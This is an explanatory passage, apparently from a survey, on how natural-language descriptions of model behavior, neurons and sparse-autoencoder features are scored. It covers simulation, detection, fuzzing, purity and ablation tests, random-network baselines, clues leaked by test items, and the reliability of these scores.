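The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first test, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no part in the scoring during training, predicted whether the target would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the target's description. In the second, Gemini used the description to write new requests that the target should refuse. The table shows the NSG from the first test and the percentage of requests in the second that the target refused.

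| What the training adjusted | NSG | Refused as described |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36 |
| Descriptions | 0.81 | 92 |
| Responses | −0.29 | 62 |
| Both | 0.66 | 91 |

An NSG of 0.81 is far above anything in Mayne and colleagues' study, but examples of the new descriptions make it less impressive. One user asked the target model to check applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the university's traditional values. Before training, the model claimed that it would not produce discriminatory content, but it offered to help with this request. After training on descriptions, it still offered to help, but its description now ruled out only extreme material such as suicide instructions, recipes for illegal explosives and the home addresses of public figures.

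The new description is more accurate and would be more useful to an auditor, because the old one included a restraint that the model didn't exercise. But it provides little information about discrimination. Other descriptions changed in the same way. When asked how it handles questions about its own identity and emotions, the trained model replied that it wouldn't explain how to hack credit card systems. A predictor may learn from such statements mainly that the model rarely refuses anything. Giving the predictor a note with only that information would be a useful control. The 92 percent in the second test is also easier to reach with these descriptions, since many chatbots already refuse to give recipes for explosives.

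Training the responses had the opposite effect. The model now declined to judge the applicants' cultural fit. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 15 to 0.5 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 percent. Yet the descriptions made Gemini's predictions worse than before, because they were still vague and Gemini interpreted them differently than the judges used in training did. A model can become more consistent with its stated rules, as those judges read them, without becoming easier for others to predict.

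Adjusting both gave results in between, with an NSG of 0.66 and a 3.5 percent attack success rate. If the model's behavior is acceptable, the developer only needs to change the description. If the model helps users discriminate, an accurate description helps the developer find the problem but doesn't fix it.

A simpler experiment gives better evidence that training can improve a model's reports about itself. Pres and colleagues trained a language model to write sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with a different chance of heads. They also taught it to state that chance for half the coins. For 40 of the other 50, they then rewarded the model when the chance it stated fit the sequences it wrote.

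The second stage left out the remaining ten coins. Pres and colleagues used R² to compare the chances the model stated for these coins with the share of heads in its sequences. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that always states the average. It rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while a model that had learned the true chances for all 90 other coins reached 0.62. The training therefore seems to have taught the model something general about reporting its own behavior, although ten coins is a small sample.

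This kind of training needs examples of the behavior being explained. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that there were too few refusals to distinguish a precise rule from a vague one. Pres and colleagues also expect the method to miss rare behavior, such as harmful compliance that occurs only with an unusual phrasing. They did not test whether the descriptions remain accurate when people deliberately search for such phrasings.

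## How are descriptions of neurons and features scored?

Researchers check a description of a neuron by comparing it with the neuron's activations, but a network has too many neurons for people to do this by hand. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to automate the comparison, and many later methods are variations on it.

### Predicting activations token by token

The target was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. OpenAI ran 50,000 passages through the target and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4 read these passages along with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. As the predictor, GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and estimated how active the neuron would be at each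 token. The explanation score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron activates strongly on "back" and weakly on "again" in the sentence "We walked back home again". The table shows the activations a predictor might estimate from a good description and from one that is too broad.

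| | We | walked | back | home | again | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Estimate from "returning" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Estimate from "movement" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

With "returning", the real and estimated activations both average 2. The products of their deviations from that average at each token add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is 60 ÷ √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. Missing the weak activation on "again" lowers the correlation only a little, while the false alarm on "walked" lowers it a lot.

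If the sentence were "We sat back home again", both descriptions would lead to the same estimates and score 0.97. A description that is too broad loses points only if the test text contains words that fit it but don't activate the neuron.

The score depends on the pattern of the estimates, not their overall size. A predictor that wrote 1 instead of 10 on "back" would also score 0.97. Unlike a simulatability gain, the score doesn't subtract how well the predictor would do without the description. Zero is a rough substitute for that baseline, because estimates unrelated to the neuron should score about zero on average.

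### Which text to test on

Neurons tend to activate rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of the passages that activate a neuron most and randomly selected passages. The top passages guarantee some strong activations, and the random ones include text on which the neuron should be inactive.

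Mixing top and random passages makes neurons look easier to describe than they are, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and the passages that activate them most strongly may show only one. Paulo and colleagues consider the mixture a way to reduce noise that takes little compute but adds some bias. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were generally low and fell in deeper layers, though the top-and-random scores were more encouraging.

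OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the target model. Just over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found many wrong predictions even among the best-scoring descriptions.

A low score could mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed it, or that the predictor misused it. All three probably contributed. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and were also better predictors. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description raised the scores. Scores were much lower for larger target models, which suggests that some neurons have no short description.

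A description might also help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that people couldn't follow. To check for this, OpenAI asked people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones that scored higher.

Combinations of neurons might be easier to describe than single neurons. OpenAI started with a random weighted combination of neurons, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the weights so that the combination's activations matched the predictor's estimates more closely, and then repeated the last two steps. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for the combinations. The layer therefore contains patterns that are easy to describe, but the target model may not use them, because the search selected them for being easy to describe.

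### Putting the estimates back into the network

Correlation was OpenAI's second choice. Their preferred test was an intervention, in which they replace the neuron's real activations with the predictor's estimates while the target model runs. If the description is good, the target's output should barely change. For comparison, they replace the activations with the neuron's average, which removes all information about when it is active:

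Ablation score = 1 − (output change with the estimates ÷ output change with the average)

The output at each token is a set of probabilities for the next token. OpenAI measured the change in output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, and averaged it over tokens and passages. If replacing the real activations with their average changes the output by 0.010, and replacing them with the estimates changes it by 0.004, the ablation score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6, on the same scale as NSG.

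Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard. Its advantage over correlation, which treats all errors of the same size alike, is that it weights errors by their effect on the model's output. A wrong estimate doesn't lower the score at a token where the neuron has no influence on the output, but may lower it a lot where the output depends on the neuron. Ablation scores take a lot of compute, though, and OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable substitute, so they mostly used that.

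A description could get a perfect ablation score without telling the reader what a neuron's activity is for. The description "full stops" might let a reader estimate the activity of OpenAI's full-stop neuron perfectly, and putting perfect estimates back into the network changes nothing.

### Yes or no instead of a number

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, so scoring their descriptions requires tests that take less compute. Such tests are also more reasonable for sparse autoencoders, because a feature is inactive on nearly all text and most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a description as a way of sorting text by whether the feature is active, and they developed two main tests based on this idea.

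In *detection*, the predictor reads a description and five short passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. One example in the prompt uses a description of the "tight end" position in American football, which fits a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski but not one about a defensive end. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the predictor predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. In the football example, "tight end" would be correct to mark, unlike "to the".

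Each feature gets 100 passages that activate it and 100 that don't. The activating passages come in equal numbers from ten levels of activation, from the weakest to the strongest. The range matters because descriptions based only on the strongest passages tend to be too narrow. For one feature, the explainer (the model that writes the descriptions) was given only the strongest passages and described the idea of a buffer that separates or protects things. When it was given passages from the whole range, it added informal words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". The second description raised detection accuracy from 74 to 93 percent.

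Using passages from the whole range of activation levels can also make a description worse. For another feature, which is about food and often leftovers, the description based on the strongest passages was right 89 percent of the time in detection. The description based on all levels referred vaguely to words near prepositions and articles, and it scored 54 percent.

Paulo and colleagues also tested the predictor with random descriptions, a control that OpenAI's score lacks. In one set of experiments, the typical feature scored 0.51 in both detection and fuzzing with a random description. With its own description, it scored 0.74 in detection and 0.76 in fuzzing. Real descriptions therefore removed about half of the errors the predictor made with random ones.

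Two cheaper tests don't require the predictor to answer questions. In the embedding test, a small model turns the description and the passages into lists of numbers, and the score depends on whether the description is more similar to the activating passages than to the others. The surprisal test measures whether the description makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict. The table compares four of the tests by cost and by how well their rankings of descriptions agree with human ratings. The costs are based on 100 passages per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the predictor for every test except the embedding test.

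| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (OpenAI's method) | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The last column is weak evidence for any of the tests, because humans rated only 81 descriptions and ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves prediction. The cost of simulation rises to $18,700 if the predictor has to generate its estimates one token at a time, which is the only option with commercial models that don't provide probabilities for the tokens in the prompt.

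The tests can disagree because they require different knowledge. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a description about verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. A predictor that sees a mark on the word "is" can recognize a linking verb, but almost every passage contains one, so the description is little help in finding the passages that activate the feature. Another feature is active on web addresses that contain a query, and its description scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. Recognizing a marked web address is easy, but in simulation the predictor has to work out which parts of the address activate the feature.

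### Precision, recall and purity

In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, explains the two ways a description can fail. For example, a feature might be active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every passage that activates the feature, so its *recall* is high. But it also fits many passages that don't activate the feature, so its *precision* is low. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses the passages with "stop" after "won't".

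Simulation mostly measures recall if nearly all the test passages activate the feature. A predictor could mark "stop" wherever it appears and still do well. Detection also measures precision because it includes inactive passages, but randomly chosen ones make the test easy. Suppose that 100 passages in a million activate the feature, all of them containing "stop" in a particular context, and that another 1,000 contain "stop" in other contexts. A random sample of 100 inactive passages would probably include none of those 1,000, and in that case the description "the word 'stop'" would get a perfect detection score. Its precision over the full million would be only 9 percent, because just 100 of the 1,100 passages containing "stop" activate the feature.

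Fuzzing has a similar limit because the wrongly marked tokens are random and often unrelated to the description. EleutherAI suggests using harder cases, such as passages that activate a similar feature.

Another approach is to have a language model write new text from the description and check whether it activates the feature. This tests precision directly, because text that fits a good description should activate the feature. The test may miss part of what the feature responds to, for instance if the model writes only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". EleutherAI had a model write ten texts per description, and for many descriptions none of the ten activated the feature. They couldn't tell how many of these failures were due to the description and how many to the model that wrote the texts.

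Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) combine four measures in *FADE*, including a version of this writing test that they call clarity. For *purity*, a language model reads real passages with different levels of feature activation and rates whether each one contains what the description names. Puri and colleagues discard the borderline cases and rank the rest from highest to lowest activation. At each passage that fits the description, they calculate the share of passages up to that point in the ranking that fit. Purity is the average of these shares.

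For example, suppose three of five passages fit the description. If they rank first, second and fourth, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) ÷ 3 = 0.92. If they rank second, fourth and fifth, it is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5) ÷ 3 = 0.53. The second score is lower because some passages that don't fit activate the feature more strongly than those that do. A third measure, responsiveness, uses the same ratings and is an AUC rescaled so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5.

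The statistical name for purity is "average precision", but it is closer to EleutherAI's recall than to its precision. EleutherAI's precision is the share of passages fitting the description that activate the feature. Purity depends on the share of strongly activating passages that fit the description. Purity is low when a feature responds to several unrelated things and the description names only one.

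A description can have high purity and still be too broad. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having some experience under one's belt, but its description was "belt". The passages that activated it contained the word, so purity was high. Clarity was low because text written from the description mostly used the word in other senses. Puri and colleagues also found many descriptions of neurons with high simulation scores and low purity, so relying on a single score can miss problems. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows their advice and uses detection alongside all four measures to score descriptions in a structured language.

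### Comparing sparse autoencoders

These scores were meant to judge descriptions, but researchers now also use them to compare ways of dividing a network into parts. If the explainer and the predictor stay the same, higher scores should mean that the features are easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found that features scored much higher than neurons, and autoencoders with more features scored higher than those with fewer.

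Smaller differences in score are harder to interpret. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored features from three types of autoencoder with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026). They also varied the source of the text, the random choice of passages, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected every score more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on the smaller of their two target models, the random choice of passages alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. If two papers report different scores for two autoencoders, the difference may therefore come only from their procedures.

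### People as raters

Researchers who ask people to judge descriptions of neurons in image models have usually shown them the images that activate a neuron most and asked whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall. If the top images all show lizards, "animals" fits them all, even if the neuron doesn't respond to any other animal.

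Ideally, the score would be the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing across all images. Raters mark which images contain, say, a lizard, rather than estimating activations, and a description is good if the neuron's activations are high on the marked images. But labeling all 50,000 images in a standard collection would cost about $600 per description, and a small random sample might not contain a lizard.

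Their solution is to choose images that are likely to be informative. The researchers use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, to predict which images contain a lizard. They then show people more of the images that, based on this prediction and the neuron's activation, probably contribute a lot to the correlation. To avoid bias, they give these images less weight, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one tenth as much.

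Raters' mistakes are the other problem. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of the study, raters were wrong about 23 percent of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate would find about 38 of them and also report lizards in roughly 11,500 others.

The researchers therefore combine the raters' answers with an estimate of how common the described thing is. Suppose an image has a 5 percent chance of containing a lizard before anyone looks at it. If two of three raters report a lizard, the chance rises only to about 15 percent, although a majority vote would have counted the image as containing one. If all three report a lizard, the chance rises to about 66 percent.

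With both improvements, the researchers tested 1,000 descriptions for $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 for random sampling and majority votes. The descriptions came from five methods and covered 100 neurons in each of two image models. The best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is because these methods focus on the strongest activations and produce overly specific descriptions.

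Replacing the raters with SigLIP's predictions increased the error by only about 15 percent and made the test much cheaper, though both versions rely on SigLIP to some extent.

### Neurons with several meanings

The most successful method in that study comes from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. SigLIP estimates how likely it is that an image shows a dog or a cat, and the weighted sum of those estimates predicts the neuron's activation. The paper used these predictions to extend OpenAI's simulation test to image models. In the study with human raters, the method did best even when each description could name only one thing. The researchers attribute this to its being the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations.

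In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do something similar for language models. One AI agent drafts a broad description from the passages that activate a neuron most, and another breaks the draft into single conditions. A third agent groups similar conditions, and a fourth repeatedly rewrites each group's description, using its explanation score as feedback. They found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

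The rewriting raised the average scores by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Liu and colleagues fit each description to the passages in its own group. Each description therefore doesn't have to cover the neuron's other meanings. To predict the neuron's activity on new text, a person needs all the descriptions and has to work out which apply.

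### Describing what a feature does

Predicting a feature's activation is only a step towards predicting the model's behavior. Suppose the loan model had a feature described as "late payments", and a predictor could use that description to estimate the feature's activation perfectly for every applicant. Those estimates still wouldn't show whether the feature makes a refusal more likely or has no effect on the rest of the network.

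Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. EleutherAI found a feature in the language model Pythia that is active on a mix of function words and punctuation marks, but makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. The description "promotes female pronouns" is accurate, though it would be hard to use in a detection test. The predictor would have to do next-word prediction itself, working out from each passage whether Pythia was about to write "she".

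Paulo and colleagues developed *intervention scoring* for such features. They let the target model continue a prompt normally, then let it continue the prompt again with the feature turned up. Another language model, the scorer, reads each continuation, and they measure how probable it then finds the description of the feature's effect:

Intervention score = average of [ln p(description, given the text with the intervention) − ln p(description, given the normal text)]

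If the intervention makes the description eight times as probable, that prompt contributes ln 8, or about 2.1. The scorer estimates how probable the description is given the behavior, whereas the usual test predicts the behavior from the description.

A strong enough intervention can make the target model repeat the same few words regardless of the prompt, which makes the intervention's effect easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the target's output probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. At equal strength, features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than features from an untrained one, and real descriptions scored higher than random ones.

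Intervention scores were slightly higher for features with low fuzzing scores. For example, a feature that makes the target produce words about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6. A low score on the activation tests can therefore mean that researchers described what activates the feature when they should have described its effect on the output.

The fourth measure in FADE also uses interventions. Puri and colleagues set a feature to several different strengths and count how many of the target's continuations contain what the description names. They call the result faithfulness, though it is narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense:

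Faithfulness = (highest share at any strength − share with the feature off) ÷ (1 − share with the feature off)

The formula has the same form as NSG. If 10 percent of continuations mention food with the feature off and 55 percent do at the most effective strength, the score is (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. If no setting increases the share, the score is 0.

A high score means that the feature can be used to steer the model towards the topic. Because the formula uses the most effective steering strength, which may be far from the feature's usual activation, the score doesn't show how much the feature affects ordinary text. To predict the model's output on a new input, a reader would need to know how active the feature will be, what it does at that level, and how other features add to its effect or cancel it.

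## Can a description score well without being a good explanation?

A description can get a perfect explanation score even if half of its predictions would fail in a fairer test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score uses ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. The top five contain "2000", so the description predicts the activity there correctly. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test text. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Otherwise, the wrong description will usually score as high as the right one.

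### Text that the test leaves out

The same paper looked for such mistakes in 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under OpenAI's method. To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these words fit the description.

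Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the words that fit a description did not activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the words that activated the neuron did not fit its description. The descriptions were still informative, since they scored 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero.

The correlation between this combined measure and OpenAI's score was −0.1. All 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be small over such a narrow range, so this is weaker evidence against OpenAI's score than it seems. But it suggests that a description that scores 0.95 is no safer to rely on than one that scores 0.8.

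Some of the mistakes were systematic. One neuron had the description "days of the week", but it was active on days only when they followed the word "on", and it was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another had a description about small or minor changes, but it was about equally active on words such as "major" and "enormous". In most cases, though, the words that the description missed were unrelated to it and formed a coherent group, as one would expect of a neuron with several meanings.

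OpenAI, however, had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant the description accounted for most of the neuron's behavior at its strongest activations. The audit counted any activation above zero, so some of the words that lowered recall may have barely activated the neuron. Precision also depends on how one reads a description. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, leave less room for interpretation, and their precision was higher (0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others).

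The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's output. For example, they ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but gave some of its neurons the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer "2001". On most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly selected ones. Neurons selected by descriptions that mentioned numbers did better than random ones, but neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words in the test prompts had a much larger effect.

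This result is partly about neurons, because the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. Even an accurate description of one neuron might therefore give little information about the output. The neurons that tracked the test words also had an advantage, because the researchers used the test prompts to select them. Still, the success of those neurons means that influential neurons existed and that the descriptions mostly failed to identify them.

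*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the kind of harder test passages that EleutherAI suggested, in which a similar feature is active but the tested feature is not. If the tested feature responds to "2000" and a similar one responds to "2001", these passages are likely to reveal the mistake in the example.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the opposite example, a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. About nine in ten random samples of 1,000 tokens would contain neither. On those samples, always predicting "inactive" would be right every time, regardless of the description.

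### Features of an untrained network

An accurate description may also reveal nothing about what the target model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with versions whose parameters were random. Some of the random versions were the models before any training. For others, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

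For the largest Pythia model, descriptions of features got about the same fuzzing scores whether the model was trained or had random parameters, even though a model with random parameters has learned nothing about language. For the smallest model, descriptions of the random versions' features scored relatively low, so fuzzing scores can sometimes be used to tell trained models from random ones.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that should have ruled out high scores. A token normally enters the network as the same list of numbers each time it appears. They replaced this list with new random numbers at each appearance, so nothing consistent connected the text to the activations. Scores fell nearly to chance. The method therefore doesn't produce a convincing description for every feature, but any consistent connection between text and activations may be enough for a high score, whether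 or not the network learned it.

In the random networks, features usually responded to a single token. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers", and its top examples included tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A description such as "the word 'trainers'" would predict the feature's activity very well, but someone could write the same rule without a neural network.

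To measure how common such features were, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activation is on one token and higher if it is spread over many. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where more abstract features are expected. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show that rise. Features in the random models also tended to have worse descriptions the more tokens they responded to. Some features in the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions. These are the best candidates for learned concepts, but an average score doesn't show whether an autoencoder has any.

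Random networks have describable features because language is already structured, with most words and topics absent from most passages, and random layers preserve much of this structure. Suppose the activations going into a layer are *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists which few of many possible things are present and the matrix *D* mixes them together. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the mixing but leaves *z* the same, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments with small random networks, the output sometimes looked even easier to separate into a few parts than the input.

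On this view, the descriptions are correct and the random network contains a "trainers" feature. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their result weakens the case for treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation.

Other ways of finding features may better distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a network's own dimensions, without training an autoencoder. In Qwen 3.5-4B, its discovery score was 0.801 for the trained model and 0.608 for a random version. Two other models showed similar gaps.

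Another check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point and see whether a feature reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every one, and a smaller group in almost none. The recurring features had higher detection scores and 4.5 times as many perfect scores. Removing them also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing non-recurring features, even four times as many of them. High scores are therefore somewhat associated with importance to the model's predictions, but they don't guarantee that a particular feature is important.

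### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced randomness into the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction, the pattern that the feature adds when the autoencoder reconstructs the language model's activations. Training normally adjusts both the encoder and the decoder.

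Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, each under one of three restrictions. The first kept a random decoder fixed. The second kept a random encoder fixed except for its activation thresholds. The third let the decoder's directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which of 100 passages activated each feature. For one common type of autoencoder, average accuracy was 0.90 with normal training and 0.88 with the third restriction.

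The small difference is not very surprising, because the test depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder in the third version could still learn that. The directions could also change substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36 percent of its squared length in a learned direction (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The random encoder is a harder test for descriptions, because training can barely affect when its features are active. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore raises scores substantially, although some features get good descriptions with almost no learning.

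The description scores also came from a single run, so a gap of 0.02 is hard to interpret. But the third version did well on an intervention test too. That test changes some features on the word "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still treats French as its language. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders. Clearly beating these baselines would be better evidence that a new autoencoder had learned meaningful features than a high score alone.

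### Clues in the test items

How researchers prepare a test can also give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. In fuzzing, the predictor judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. Each test had 20 passages that activated the feature and 5 that did not. The activating passages were 17 tokens long and centered on the strongest activation, so the ninth token was nearly always marked. In the other passages, the software marked tokens at fixed positions that almost never included the ninth.

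A simple rule can exploit this by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the description or the words in the passage. Chen compared this rule with the language models that had served as predictors in 1,001 stored tests of 500 features. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on the others, so always answering "yes" would score only 0.5, even though it would be right on 20 of 25 passages.

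Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. Chen had to infer which version of the code was used, and the version affects where the marks fall in inactive passages. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage would not be statistically clear. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so their positions don't affect it. It scored 0.969. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9.

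Other tests contain different clues. EleutherAI's current software no longer centers the passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive ones. A rule based on that position scored 0.978 on tests that Chen built with the software. The software also drew overlapping sets of passages for writing and testing descriptions, so the explainer had already been given 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids such overlap by taking the two sets from different articles.

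OpenAI's published data for simulation also contains a clue, because the five passages that activate a neuron most come first. Chen predicted an activation of 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. This scored 0.227 on average over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not have the order of the passages, so it can't have used this clue. The comparison shows that a score calculated over all tokens at once rewards a predictor for finding the right passages, even if it does not identify which words in them activate the neuron.

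The predictors may not have used a clue even if it could produce a high score. In a few of the Neuronpedia tests, the ninth-token clue pointed to the wrong answer, and the language models still answered most of these correctly. But each model had only 16 such cases, and Chen could not rule out that the models used the number of marks.

Chen also tested whether the clues change which features look easiest to describe, and did not find that they do. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers, to predict the activations of 49 features. Its average score was 0.478 on the Neuronpedia passages and 0.331 on 64-token passages of ordinary web text, where the strongest activation could be anywhere. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The sets differed in other ways, including passage length, so the clues may explain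 only part of the drop in score. The test was also too small to rule out some changes in the ranking.

On the web text, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when it received other features' descriptions. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters also depended on the descriptions, scoring 0.194 with the right ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Descriptions can therefore make predictions much better when position alone gives little help.

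Clues in the test passages are a bigger problem when researchers train the predictor on the same kind of test. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features when given their descriptions. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83 percent as high. The network trained with descriptions scored only 0.193 on web text.

### Scores that change with the sample

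Even a test without clues is of little use if repeating it gives a different result. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the testing procedure affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. They also measured how consistently each feature scored when they changed one part of the procedure at a time.

Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

Reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

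If scores vary between features with a variance of 0.01, and between draws for the same feature with a variance of 0.03, reliability is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. A reliability of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score. At 0, a feature's score in one test doesn't help predict whether it will score higher or lower than other features in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything under 0.5 poor. The table gives reliability for Pythia-160M features first, then for Apertus-8B features.

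| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

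Rewording a description usually changed its score little, except in fuzzing. Drawing new passages from the same collection of text made simulation and purity scores almost unrelated to the previous ones. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random selections would, or less. An engineer who uses one of these scores to pick the ten "most interpretable" features might therefore get a nearly random set.

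A score can have low reliability without being mostly noise. If the features hardly differ from one another, reliability is low because the test has little to detect. Scores may also differ between text sources for a real reason, since a feature that responds to program code should score differently on Wikipedia. That can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

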